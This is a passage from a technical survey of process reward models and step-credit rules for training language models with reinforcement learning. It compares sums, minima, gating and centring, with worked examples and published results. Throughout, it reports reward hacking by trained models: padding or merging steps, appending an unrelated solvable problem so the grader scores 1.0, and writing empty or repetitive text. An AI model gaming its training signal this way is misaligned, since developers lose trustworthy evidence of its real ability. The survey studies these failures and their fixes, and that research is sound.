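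$$V_{\text{new}}(s) = \gamma \max_{s'} V_{\text{old}}(s')$$

where $s'$ is a position that one proposed step can reach and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The model also learned to write the best next step and the reason for its rating. None of this used correct answers or a solver.

After four rounds with 25 puzzles each, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model guided the search at least as well as GPT-4o. On unfamiliar puzzles, though, its ratings guided the search less well after the early rounds before they improved. Mendes and Ritter also ran the search with an exact solver as the rater, to find the best result possible from the same proposed steps.

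Looking ahead can correct a rating, but it can also spread a mistake. If the model wrongly rates a dead end as promising, any position that leads to it may also get a high rating, because the formula takes the highest score. A winning step that GPT-4o doesn't propose has no effect on the rating. The experiment used the ratings to guide a search, not as a training reward, so it doesn't show how reliable they would be if a model learned to exploit them.

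An experiment with damaged solver labels suggests that label accuracy matters a lot. Yuan and colleagues gave each legal Sokoban move a 20% chance of having its label switched between preferred and not preferred. The share of games won fell from 28.4% to 14.6%, close to the 12.2% for outcome rewards. With a 40% chance of switching, the share was 16.8%, so the exact relationship between label accuracy and games won is unclear. These errors were random, whereas a language model may repeatedly overrate the same kind of dead end, and training would then reinforce that mistake.

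Approximate ratings can still help. In Rush Hour, Wang and colleagues replaced the solver with a small neural network that had learned to rate positions without seeing the solver's distances. The model trained with this network performed only slightly worse than the one trained with the exact solver. But the network learned from practice in one game with fixed rules, and judging arbitrary mathematical arguments is much harder.

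Yuan and colleagues also used a language model in place of a solver for customer-service tasks. DeepSeek V4 Flash suggested an action at each step, and the model being trained earned credit for matching it. The trained model's success rate was 46.4% on held-out airline tasks, compared with 34.8% for outcome rewards, and 55.3% on retail tasks, compared with 43.4%. The test sets had only 23 and 53 tasks. Because this reward measures agreement with DeepSeek's choice, it can fail to credit a different action that would have worked just as well.

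### Reachable states that end in wrong answers

Even a perfect reachability score would credit some wrong solutions. In this attempt to make 24 from 1, 1, 4 and 6, only the last step is a mistake:

- 4 × 6 = 24, leaving 1, 1, 24
- 1 × 1 = 1, leaving 1, 24
- 24 + 1 = 25, leaving 25

If each state from which 24 is still reachable earns 1 point, this solution earns 2 out of 3. In a group where every solution is wrong, it would probably get a positive advantage. It deserves this credit more than a local-validity score of 3 out of 3, because the model did everything right until the last step. But if the developer added up the points and applied the total to every step, the training signal would still be positive for the whole solution, including the final addition. Scoring each step separately could discourage the final addition and keep the rest.

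Reachability also doesn't distinguish an easy position from a hard one. The numbers 1, 1 and 24 can make 24 in many ways. With 3, 8 and 8/3, the player has to see that subtracting 8/3 from 3 leaves 1/3, and that dividing 8 by 1/3 gives 24. An exact label gives both positions the same score, although a model may almost always finish the first and never the second. A sampled label would show this difference, but it would also give a zero to the correct start of the harder puzzle.

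A model can also keep the answer reachable by doing nothing. The answer to every solvable puzzle is reachable at the start, and restating the numbers doesn't change that. Gadetsky and colleagues' models learned to write one-sentence replies that left the correct answer reachable. A reward for the change in reachability would give such replies 0, which removes the incentive to add empty steps. But a failed attempt would be penalized, so a weak model could still learn to stop early unless the reward for a correct final answer is large enough to outweigh the risk of that penalty.

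A reachability score can't detect the mistake of making 24 and then answering 4 × 6, because that mistake comes after the last step.

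## How should the scores of separate steps be combined?

A PRM scores steps one at a time, but training usually needs one number for the whole solution, or for everything from a given step onwards. The rule for combining the step scores can determine whether a right or a wrong solution gets the higher number. Suppose a PRM scores the five steps of a wrong solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the three steps of a right one 0.8 each. The PRM has correctly given the lowest score to the step that ruined the wrong solution.

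| Rule | Wrong solution | Right solution | Which scores higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.70 | 2.40 | Wrong |
| Average | 0.74 | 0.80 | Right |
| Product | 0.066 | 0.512 | Right |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.80 | Right |

The sum ranks the wrong solution higher mainly because it has more steps. The average corrects for length, but four good steps nearly offset the bad one. If the wrong solution had four more steps at 0.9, its average would rise to 0.81 and it would rank above the correct solution. The extra steps would lower its product to 0.043 and leave its minimum at 0.1.

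The product has the opposite fault, because every step score below 1 lowers it. A correct solution with thirteen steps scored at 0.8 each has a product of 0.055, lower than that of the five-step wrong solution.

No rule for combining step scores can detect a problem that none of the scores reflect. For example, if the scores measure only whether each step is valid on its own, combining them cannot reveal that 8 × 3 = 24 leads to a dead end.

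### Splitting steps and merging them

The model decides where each step ends, so the number of steps isn't fixed. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that models learn to exploit this. Their graders are language models that mark each step correct or incorrect and then give a yes-or-no verdict on the final answer. The best one also explains each mark before giving it. The researchers used these graders to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO.

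One of their rewards included an average. If the grader marked $k$ of $n$ steps correct, and its verdict $y$ was 1 for yes and 0 for no, the solution earned

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The model learned to break simple operations into many small steps. It solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps after 80 updates, and in 39 steps after 270 updates. The later solution uses one step to state that $17_b$ is a number in base $b$ and another step to state the same about $97_b$.

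Both solutions reach the correct answer, 70, so the example shows steps being split but not a wrong solution benefiting from it. Splitting helps only when a solution contains a mistake, because a flawless solution's fraction of correct steps is already 1. One wrong step in 19 gives a fraction of 0.947, and one in 39 gives 0.974. After the weight of 0.4 is applied, the difference is only about 0.01, but when every solution in a group gets the same verdict, GRPO can turn a gap that small into a full-sized advantage. Rahman and colleagues compared four ways of using the grader, and this one gave the lowest accuracy.

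Another of their rewards had the reverse effect, and the model learned to put its whole solution into a single step. This reward gave each step +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps in the solution. A flawless five-step solution then earns 0.2 per step and a flawless one-step solution earns 1, so their totals are equal. But the training method subtracts a baseline, the group's average step reward, from every step. If those two solutions form the group, the average over all six steps is 0.33. Each step of the five-step solution then scores −0.13, for a total of −0.67, while the one-step solution scores +0.67. *Stop Summation* reports the same collapse with a similar baseline, and avoided it by computing the baseline over tokens instead of steps.

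The model learned a third exploit, which did not depend on averaging, when the grader's verdict was the only reward and no rule governed the format. It appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case it had to find how many minutes a walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a matrix by −1/2, and the grader gave the response a score of 1.0. Test accuracy fell almost to zero while the training reward reached its maximum.

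Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward unless a solution contained exactly one final answer with no text after it. With that rule, the verdict alone worked well as a reward. Accuracy averaged 47.4% over six sets of problems, against 43.9% for training on known answers, and was higher on all six. In effect, the grader combines the steps after reading them all, so there is no formula for the model to exploit by changing the number of steps, although it can still exploit the grader, as the appended problems show.

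### Paying for changes

Progress scores pay for the change that a step makes. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this idea its standard form, known as potential-based shaping. Each state $s$ has a value $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and each step earns

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. They proved that adding such a reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged. They also proved that other kinds of added reward carry no such guarantee without further assumptions about the task, and traced some well-known failures to them. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper, recalls a simulated bicycle that learned to ride in circles. It earned reward for moving towards its goal and lost none for moving away.

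The guarantee comes from cancellation. With $\gamma = 1$, the rewards for a three-step solution add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If each step's score is the change in the potential $\Phi$, the scores for any number of steps $T$ add up to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, the final potential minus the initial one, because every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. Padding a solution with sentences that leave the potential unchanged therefore adds nothing to the total.

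Rollouts for the same problem share a start but can end differently. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can undo the guarantee. In its example, one ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If the start has a potential of 0 and there is no discounting, the total reward is 110 for the first ending and 1,000 for the second. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops. Without discounting, any other value would also work if right and wrong endings share it.

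Rewarding reductions in distance in the Game of 24 had this fault. With 2, 3, 7 and 8, a wrong solution ending at 25 would receive 15 points, almost as many as the 16 for a correct one. The next table uses minus the distance as the potential and sets the potential to 0 at the end of every solution.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: 8 × 3 = 24; 7 − 2 = 5; 24 − 5 = 19 | +16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
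| Right: 8 − 2 = 6; 7 − 3 = 4; 4 × 6 = 24 | −1 | −1 | +18 | 16 |

The totals are now equal, so an outcome reward of 1 puts the correct solution ahead by exactly 1. But if training uses only each rollout's total, the shaping has no effect, because RLOO and GRPO subtract the group's mean, which removes the 16 points that every rollout shares. When all the solutions in a group are wrong, every advantage is still 0.

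Any benefit therefore has to come from assigning credit step by step, and how a method does this matters. If it gives each step only that step's own reward, 8 × 3 = 24 still gets a higher reward than the good opening. The 1999 guarantee doesn't apply here because it concerns total reward. If the method instead credits each step with all the reward from that step onward, the shaping rewards add up to minus the potential of the position before the step. This sum is the same whichever step the model chose, so it works as a baseline, and training compares the outcome with how promising the position already looked. A poor potential then makes learning noisier, but it doesn't favour one step over another from the same position.

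*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested both choices with agents that work through series of images. Each task was divided into subgoals that a program can verify, and the potential is roughly the share of subgoals verified so far. A three-billion-parameter model completed 25.8% of tasks when trained with rewards for changes in this share, 22.6% when rewarded with the current share after every action, and 23.8% with no progress reward. Rewarding the current share did slightly worse than giving no progress reward, probably because the agent is rewarded repeatedly for the same subgoal.

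With a seven-billion-parameter model, they also varied how training assigns the credit:

| Reward | One advantage for the whole attempt | Separate credit for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 48.5% | 53.5% |
| Changes in verified subgoals | 54.0% | 60.0% |

Separate credit helped with both rewards. In the 54.0% result, where training uses only the total, the changes in potential don't cancel because Chen and colleagues don't give all endings the same potential. An attempt that verifies most of its subgoals and then fails keeps most of the credit, though always less than a complete attempt gets for its progress. The gain from 48.5% to 54.0% is therefore evidence for partial credit, not for shaping in the strict sense.

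### Taking the minimum

Developers who use a PRM to choose among finished solutions often rank them by their lowest step score. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards up. *Stop Summation* argues that this addition is the main reason models hack PRMs, and proposes a method called PURE that trains on the minimum instead. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a solution of $T$ steps, the return for step $t$ is

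$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_T) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step before the worst one therefore gets the same score as the worst step, on the reasoning that the earlier steps led to it, and later steps get nothing.

The researchers implement this with weights, so the rest of the training code can go on adding. They replace each score $r_i$ with

$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

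and set $\tau$ to 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. In the wrong solution scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the last step gets 99.9% of the weight and the new scores add up to 0.10. In the right solution, each step gets a third of the weight, and the total is 0.80.

One argument against sums is that their range grows with the number of steps, while a minimum stays within the range of a single score. Another is that sums can reward planning over solving. In a nine-step example from training, the first three steps only plan the solution, and several later steps are wrong. Before any baseline is subtracted, summing the scores from each step onwards gives the planning steps values of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while every solving step gets a negative value. Training on these values teaches the model to plan without ever solving. The weighted version gives all nine steps negative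 values, with the lowest at the first wrong step.

Using the lowest step score as the reward for a whole solution also penalizes the correct steps before a mistake along with the mistake, much as an outcome reward does. The best argument for process rewards was that they protect those correct steps.

For the main experiments, the researchers trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three models on about 8,000 problems from MATH. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems for the best saved version of the model from each run. In the last column, the models also earned a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems.

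| Model | Before training | Answer check only | PRM minimum only | PRM minimum and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

When the step scores were summed, training collapsed at update 25, with or without the answer checks. By update 80, average accuracy was around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. Using the minimum step score instead kept training stable for more than 200 updates, and the runs that used the PRM reached a given accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the updates needed with the answer check alone.

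The stability result is convincing because the collapse under sums was early and large. The differences in final accuracy are less convincing. Most of the 5-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the last column comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% against 60.0%. The 3.8-point gain for Qwen2.5-7B is smaller but appears on four of the five sets. The experiments don't compare the minimum with an average or a product, so they are stronger evidence that sums work badly than that the minimum works best.

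Using the minimum score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Every experiment in which the PRM was the only source of reward ended in reward hacking, the main run at update 270. Another run, which included answer checks but doubled the PRM's rewards, collapsed at update 365 after the model had started to write long, repetitive solutions that still contained the right answer. Repeating a correct step doesn't lower the minimum, and the PRM's training data contained no such repetition.

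### Learning which step decides the outcome

PURE takes the step scores as given. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar formula earlier, when training the PRM itself. The aim is to learn step scores from final answers, without human labels or sampled continuations. The paper assumes that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong, so training must identify which step was responsible.

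The PRM estimates, after each step, the probability $p_t$ that the solution already contains an error. A weighted average turns these into one probability for the whole solution:

$$\hat p = \sum_t w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Training adjusts the PRM until $\hat p$ is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much the most suspicious step dominates. For error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, which mirror the wrong solution's scores, it has this effect:

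| $\alpha$ | Weight on the bad step | Combined probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (an average) | 20% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 93% | 0.85 |
| Near 0 (the maximum) | 100% | 0.90 |

The maximum fits the researchers' assumption best, but it failed when they tried it. The PRM learned to score only the complete solution and gave a meaningless constant value for every earlier step. The last estimate comes after the PRM has processed the whole solution, so that estimate alone is enough to predict whether the answer is correct, and training does not force the earlier estimates to be useful. Spreading some weight over all the steps prevents this, but it also partly penalizes the correct opening of a wrong solution.

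The main experiments set $\alpha$ to 1. Since the probabilities lie between 0 and 1, no step can then have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another, so the combined score is closer to an average than the name "weakest link" suggests.

On ProcessBench, the method scored 40.2 with a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 38.1 for the best other method tested that also starts from final answers. With a smaller model, the scores were 37.6 and 30.9. Jia and colleagues chose $\alpha$ on the MATH part of ProcessBench, and without that part the larger model's lead shrinks from about 2 points to 1. Both seven-billion-parameter scores are also far below the 73.5 of Qwen's own PRM of the same size.

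The assumption often fails in mathematics, where many right answers follow from flawed steps. It fails more usefully in Countdown, where a solution that opens with 8 × 3 = 24 and never makes an arithmetic error is still wrong, so the PRM would have to give some step a low score. With enough examples it might learn to give the opening that low score, which would bring its scores closer to reachability than to local validity. Jia and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they did not use their PRM to train a model because of the obstacle of reward hacking. They suggest that a PRM which needs only final answers would be easy to keep retraining alongside the model.

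### Scores that depend on the earlier steps

The product punishes long solutions because ordinary PRM scores aren't designed for multiplication. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a PRM whose scores are. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), defines $h(t)$ as the probability that step $t$ makes the correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The chance that the solution is still on course after $T$ steps is then

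$$S(T) = (1 - h(1))(1 - h(2)) \cdots (1 - h(T))$$

and each step earns $r_t = \log(1 - h(t))$. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the step rewards add up to $\log S(T)$, and ordinary training code can use them. No reward is ever above 0, so extra steps can't raise the total.

If the scores from the opening example were values of $1 - h(t)$, the wrong solution would receive −2.72 and the right one −0.67. A solution's length doesn't necessarily lower its total if the PRM has learned its task. For example, if a thirteen-step solution had an overall chance of 0.8 of being correct, its steps would have an average score of about 0.98.

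Training raises $S(T)$ for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. For those others, it also uses step labels to teach the PRM to identify the step where the solution first went wrong. When the researchers removed these labels and used the PRM to pick the best of 128 solutions, accuracy on MATH problems fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. With labels for a tenth of the data, it was 47.6%. Jia and colleagues try to do without such labels.

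In reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues compared CRM with PURE and other methods, starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These are averages over the six problem sets in their results:

| Reward | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

CRM without answer checks did better than PURE with them. With an ordinary PRM, the reward rose while accuracy fell, as the model filled its solutions with repetition. This did not happen in CRM's run. Some of CRM's lead over PURE is uncertain. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, CRM scored 43.3% against PURE's 26.6%, a difference of five problems, and adding answer checks to CRM lowered its score to 33.3%.

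Zhang and colleagues present CRM as potential-based shaping, with $\log S(t)$ as the potential. The formula has that form, but the 1999 guarantee for such shaping doesn't apply. Grześ showed that the guarantee requires right and wrong endings to have the same potential, and CRM works because their potentials differ. When answers aren't checked, CRM is the only reward, so if all endings had the same potential, every solution would earn the same total. CRM is better described as a learned estimate of whether the solution is correct, divided among its steps, so its safety depends on how good that estimate is.

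### A text that makes no claims

Models trained on PRM scores have learned to reply with an empty sentence, which contains no wrong step. Suppose a PRM gives such a sentence a score of 0.99. The table compares it with the correct solution, whose three steps each scored 0.8.

| Rule | Empty sentence | Right solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.99 | 2.40 |
| Sum, with the sentence written three times | 2.97 | 2.40 |
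| Average | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Minimum | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| CRM rewards, added up | −0.01 | −0.67 |
| Shaping with a shared end value, plus 1 for a right answer | $c$ | $c + 1$ |

The sum is the only rule for raw scores that ranks one empty sentence below the right solution, but a model can still outscore that solution by adding more empty sentences of preparation. The minimum, the average and the product encourage a model to write almost nothing. Shaping ranks the right solution higher because the constant $c$ is the same for both texts, so their totals differ only by the outcome reward. If the end values differed, as they do in progress scores, a weak model could still gain by stopping early.

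In theory, CRM fails because its formulas treat a solution that never goes wrong as one that ends correctly, which is true only of solutions that end with an answer. An empty sentence doesn't make the answer unreachable, so $h$ should be close to 0 and the reward close to its maximum. Zhang and colleagues report no collapse of this kind, but the formula doesn't rule it out. The weighted average that Jia and colleagues use doesn't help either, because with a single step it returns that step's own score.

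The problem comes from the PRM and affects all these rules. A simple repair would be to treat stopping as a separate step and score it 0 if the text contains no answer. The minimum and the product would then be 0, and CRM's total would be as low as the training code allows. The average would be 0.50 for a single empty sentence, but 0.90 for ten. The sum wouldn't change, because the extra step would add 0.

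The answer checks in PURE do something similar on the problems that have them. They prevented the collapse in the original experiments, but not reliably in those of Gadetsky and colleagues. The format rule in *ScalePRM* covers every problem and doesn't require known answers, since it only checks whether the text contains exactly one final answer. A model could still satisfy it by writing only an answer. The grader would then have to judge a guess with no steps to check for mistakes.

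## Should a wrong solution receive any step credit?

Researchers who train on both step scores and final answers have tried four policies for wrong solutions:

- Give them no step credit.
- Credit them only by comparison with other wrong solutions to the same problem.
- Use step scores only when every solution in the group is wrong.
- Credit the correct steps that come before the first mistake.

The policies differ most in all-wrong groups, where an outcome reward gives no signal. Such groups are common in ordinary mathematics too. *VeriGate* reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got every attempt wrong on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the training problems. On DAPO-MATH, a harder collection, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

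No experiment seems to compare all four policies. The evidence for each comes from separate studies that used different models and step scores.

### No credit without a correct answer

Gating multiplies the step credit by the outcome reward. If a correct answer is worth $\alpha$, the step score is $s$ and its weight is $\lambda$, a solution earns

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}}\,(\alpha + \lambda s)$$

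A wrong solution has an outcome reward of 0 and earns nothing, so training can't favour it for its steps.

A Stanford student project compared rewards with and without a gate. GPT-4o-mini scored the last five steps of each solution for correctness and for whether the stated confidence was justified. The students used these scores to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the harder problems in MATH.

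| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 52% |
| Half outcome, half step score | 50% |
| The same, with the step score paid only for correct answers | 59% |

Training used only two rollouts per problem, so GRPO gave even a tiny difference in reward between two wrong solutions as much weight as the difference between a right and a wrong one.

If both solutions are right, the rewards in the last two rows are identical. If only one is right, it nearly always scores higher under either reward, because the wrong one would need a step score more than one point higher to beat it, on a scale from −0.2 to 1.1. Apart from a penalty for very long solutions, the gate therefore matters almost only when both solutions are wrong. This makes the nine-point gap between the rows a fairly direct estimate of the harm that step credit did in groups where every solution was wrong.

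The estimate is also very noisy. The students trained for only 100 to 200 updates, and they tested on about 100 problems on GSM8K. If the MATH test was the same size, the gap is nine problems. On GSM8K, the ungated mixture did better than the outcome reward, scoring 81% against 74%. All-wrong pairs should be rarer there. If each attempt had a 74% chance of success, about 7% of pairs would be all-wrong, compared with 23% at a 52% chance. The students did not try the gated reward on GSM8K.

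As in Countdown, a gated reward still ranks the correct solutions. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, make this ranking the main purpose. A judge gives each correct solution a single mark for its reasoning, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. If $C$ is the set of correct solutions in a group, solution $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \begin{cases} \dfrac{s_i - \bar s_C}{\sigma_C} & \text{if } i \text{ is correct and } C \text{ has at least two members} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

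where $\bar s_C$ and $\sigma_C$ are the mean and standard deviation of the marks in $C$. The table gives the highest accuracy that Qwen2.5-7B reached on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems.

| Reward | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 46.3% |
| Outcome multiplied by the judge's mark | 46.7% |
| PAPO | 51.3% |

Training on the judge's score alone raised accuracy to 44.0%, but then the solutions grew longer and accuracy fell to 2.4%. PAPO, the best-tested form of gating, beat the outcome reward in 28 of 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks.

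Multiplying the two scores is also a gate, yet that version barely helped. Groups in which every answer is correct can't explain this, although Tan and colleagues partly blame them, because both methods give identical advantages there. In these groups the outcome advantages are all 0, and the product equals the judge's mark, which GRPO normalises in the same way as PAPO. The difference must therefore come from mixed groups. The next table gives an example with four wrong solutions, three correct ones marked 1 and one correct one marked 0.5.

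| Solution | Outcome only | Product | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, marked 1 | +1.00 | +1.21 | +1.58 |
| Correct, marked 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.13 | −0.73 |
| Wrong | −1.00 | −0.94 | −1.00 |

PAPO separates the correct solutions more strongly, but it discourages the one with a minor fault almost as much as a wrong answer. That may be what a developer wants if the judge is reliable. If it isn't, training discourages correct reasoning, and the gate doesn't prevent this because it only limits credit for wrong solutions.

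Developers have also used gates outside mathematics. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a text collection. The first reward combined a score for the answer, a bonus for using the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Between updates 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9% while the training reward rose to about 0.50. Doubling the maximum solution length did not stop the later collapse.

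Verma then changed the reward to

$$R = F + \frac{F}{1+e^{-F}}\,b$$

where $F$ is the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and $b$ is the total of the bonus and penalties. The multiplier on $b$ is 0 when $F$ is 0, about 0.31 when $F$ is 0.5 and 0.73 when $F$ is 1. This gate opens gradually, so a half-matching answer still gets some of the credit. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped, and that results were worse in a run without the gate. One side effect is that an answer with no overlap also escapes the penalties, so a failed attempt can repeat the same search at no cost.

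The main objection to gating is that it provides no training signal when every solution in a group is wrong. Verma makes the same point about tasks on which nearly every answer is wrong, and suggests imitation training, partial credit or starting with easier problems. Gating also doesn't guarantee better results when the model does succeed. In the Countdown project that tried it, training with the gated reward scored lower than outcome-only training.

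### Credit relative to other wrong solutions

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues keep step credit for wrong solutions but remove its average. Their method, PROGRS, gives solution $i$ a PRM-based score $S_i$ and then adjusts it:

$$\tilde S_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if } i \text{ is correct} \\ S_i - \bar S_{\text{wrong}} & \text{if } i \text{ is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \tilde S_i$$

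Here $\bar S_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average score of the wrong solutions in the same group. The subtraction, called centring, matters because the PRM gave wrong solutions an average score of 0.558 out of 1. For the orderly argument that wrongly arrived at 3/4, centring cuts the bonus from 0.736 to 0.093.

Removing the centring from PROGRS lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.9% to 67.8%, slightly below the 68.4% from an outcome reward with the same number of rollouts. But the version without centring is an unusually bad way to use step scores, because PROGRS adds the score after computing the outcome advantage and nothing else subtracts a baseline from it. Every solution in an all-wrong group then gets a positive advantage, and training makes them all more likely. Ordinary GRPO would have subtracted the group's mean.

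A fairer comparison is with a method that subtracts one average from the scores of all solutions in the group, right and wrong. With four rollouts per problem, that method reached 63.8% on MATH-500, and PROGRS reached 74.1%. The paper states that PROGRS was the best of five such methods on all six benchmarks, but its table shows PROGRS ahead on only four. Subtracting the single average did better on the 2024 AIME (13.3% against 10.7%) and on AMC 2023 (50.8% against 50.3%), though each difference is less than one problem. With a seven-billion-parameter model, an outcome-only baseline also beat PROGRS on three of the six benchmarks, including AMC 2023 (66.0% against 57.0%). PROGRS led on the other three, which are larger.

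Rezaei Ravari and colleagues explain the benefit of centring as a reduction in noise. They argue that it leaves the expected gradient, the average direction of the update, unchanged. Their argument relies on an identity about $\pi(y)$, the probability that the model writes solution $y$:

$$\sum_{y} \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Subtracting the same constant from the reward of every solution therefore makes no difference on average. But PROGRS subtracts the constant only from wrong solutions, and for those alone

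$$\sum_{y \text{ wrong}} \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla P(\text{wrong})$$

This is the gradient of the model's chance of being wrong. It is zero only if no small change to the model could alter its accuracy, in which case there would be nothing to train.

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, raising it raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount, and the chance of a correct answer is now 20%. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.8 for the correct answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. Weighted by how often each occurs, these give 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16. The sum over all answers is zero, but the sum over only the wrong answers is −0.16.

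So centring does change the expected gradient. If $m$ is the average that PROGRS subtracts, and we treat it as fixed, the change is

$$-\lambda m\,\nabla P(\text{wrong}) = \lambda m\,\nabla P(\text{correct})$$

A larger reward for correct answers would add exactly this. With $m$ at 0.558, centring has about the same effect on the average update as adding 0.558$\lambda$ to the reward for each correct answer. This change is helpful, but it means the ablation measured the effect of a stronger outcome reward as well as a less noisy one. Raising the outcome reward by the same amount without centring would show how much of the gain came from each.

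Centring also doesn't stop training from reinforcing wrong solutions. In an all-wrong group, solutions that score above the average still get a positive advantage. A small $\lambda$ keeps that advantage small because PROGRS doesn't divide these scores by their standard deviation. In a mixed group of $n$ rollouts, the outcome advantage of a wrong solution is at most $-1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is about −0.38 for a group of eight. Since a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed the average by more than 1, a $\lambda$ below about 0.38 guarantees that no wrong solution in a mixed group of eight gets a positive advantage.

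The objection to this policy is that it relies on the PRM to rank wrong solutions correctly. If the PRM scores fluent steps that lead nowhere above clumsy steps that make progress, centring preserves that ranking.

PROF, which Rezaei Ravari and colleagues compare with their method, PROGRS, discards rollouts whose process and outcome signals conflict, such as a wrong solution with high step scores, instead of adjusting their scores. Discarding that solution avoids giving its good steps a negative advantage or rewarding its bad ones. But filtering can't create a signal in an all-wrong group if the remaining rollouts still get credit only for their answers. With the same base model, PROF scored 73.2% on MATH-500 and PROGRS 74.8%. PROF was well ahead on MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics questions, with 30.0% against 22.4%, and behind on the other three sets. The PROF figures come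 from its original paper, where the training setup was different, so we can't tell from them which method is better.

### Step scores only in all-wrong groups

*VeriGate* lets the outcome reward decide whenever it can. In a mixed group, training is ordinary GRPO. When every answer is correct, there is no update. Only when every answer is wrong does the PRM take over. If $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ of solution $i$, step $j$ then gets

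$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma_c}$$

Each step receives credit for its own score and the scores of all later steps. The mean and standard deviation are calculated over all steps in the group.

The experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct tested this rule with and without the restriction to all-wrong groups. They also tested a cruder score, the product of the PRM's step scores. These are averages over six sets of problems:

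| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, in every group | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only in all-wrong groups | 26.7% |
| Later-step sums, in every group | 21.7% |
| Later-step sums, only in all-wrong groups (full method) | 27.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the restriction, which turned the product of step scores from a disastrous reward into one that did slightly better than GRPO. The more careful step-by-step credit added only about another point.

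The abstract reports average relative gains over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with seven billion parameters. In absolute terms, average accuracy rose by 3.0 and 1.6 points. Most of the 3.0-point gain comes from AMC problems, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Dr. GRPO, which modifies GRPO without using a PRM, averaged 26.6% overall, so the advantage over this better outcome-only baseline is about one point.

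A further experiment trained the smaller model only on 2,969 MATH problems that it had never solved after one pass of GRPO. The average over the six sets was 24.7% with PRM credit and 14.9% with the outcome reward. This suggests that a model can learn something general from problems it always fails. However, accuracy on those problems stayed close to zero with every method.

The sum over later steps reintroduces a preference for long solutions. Suppose an all-wrong group contains a three-step and a six-step solution, and the PRM scores every step 0.8.

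| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 0 | −0.61 | −1.22 | – | – | – |
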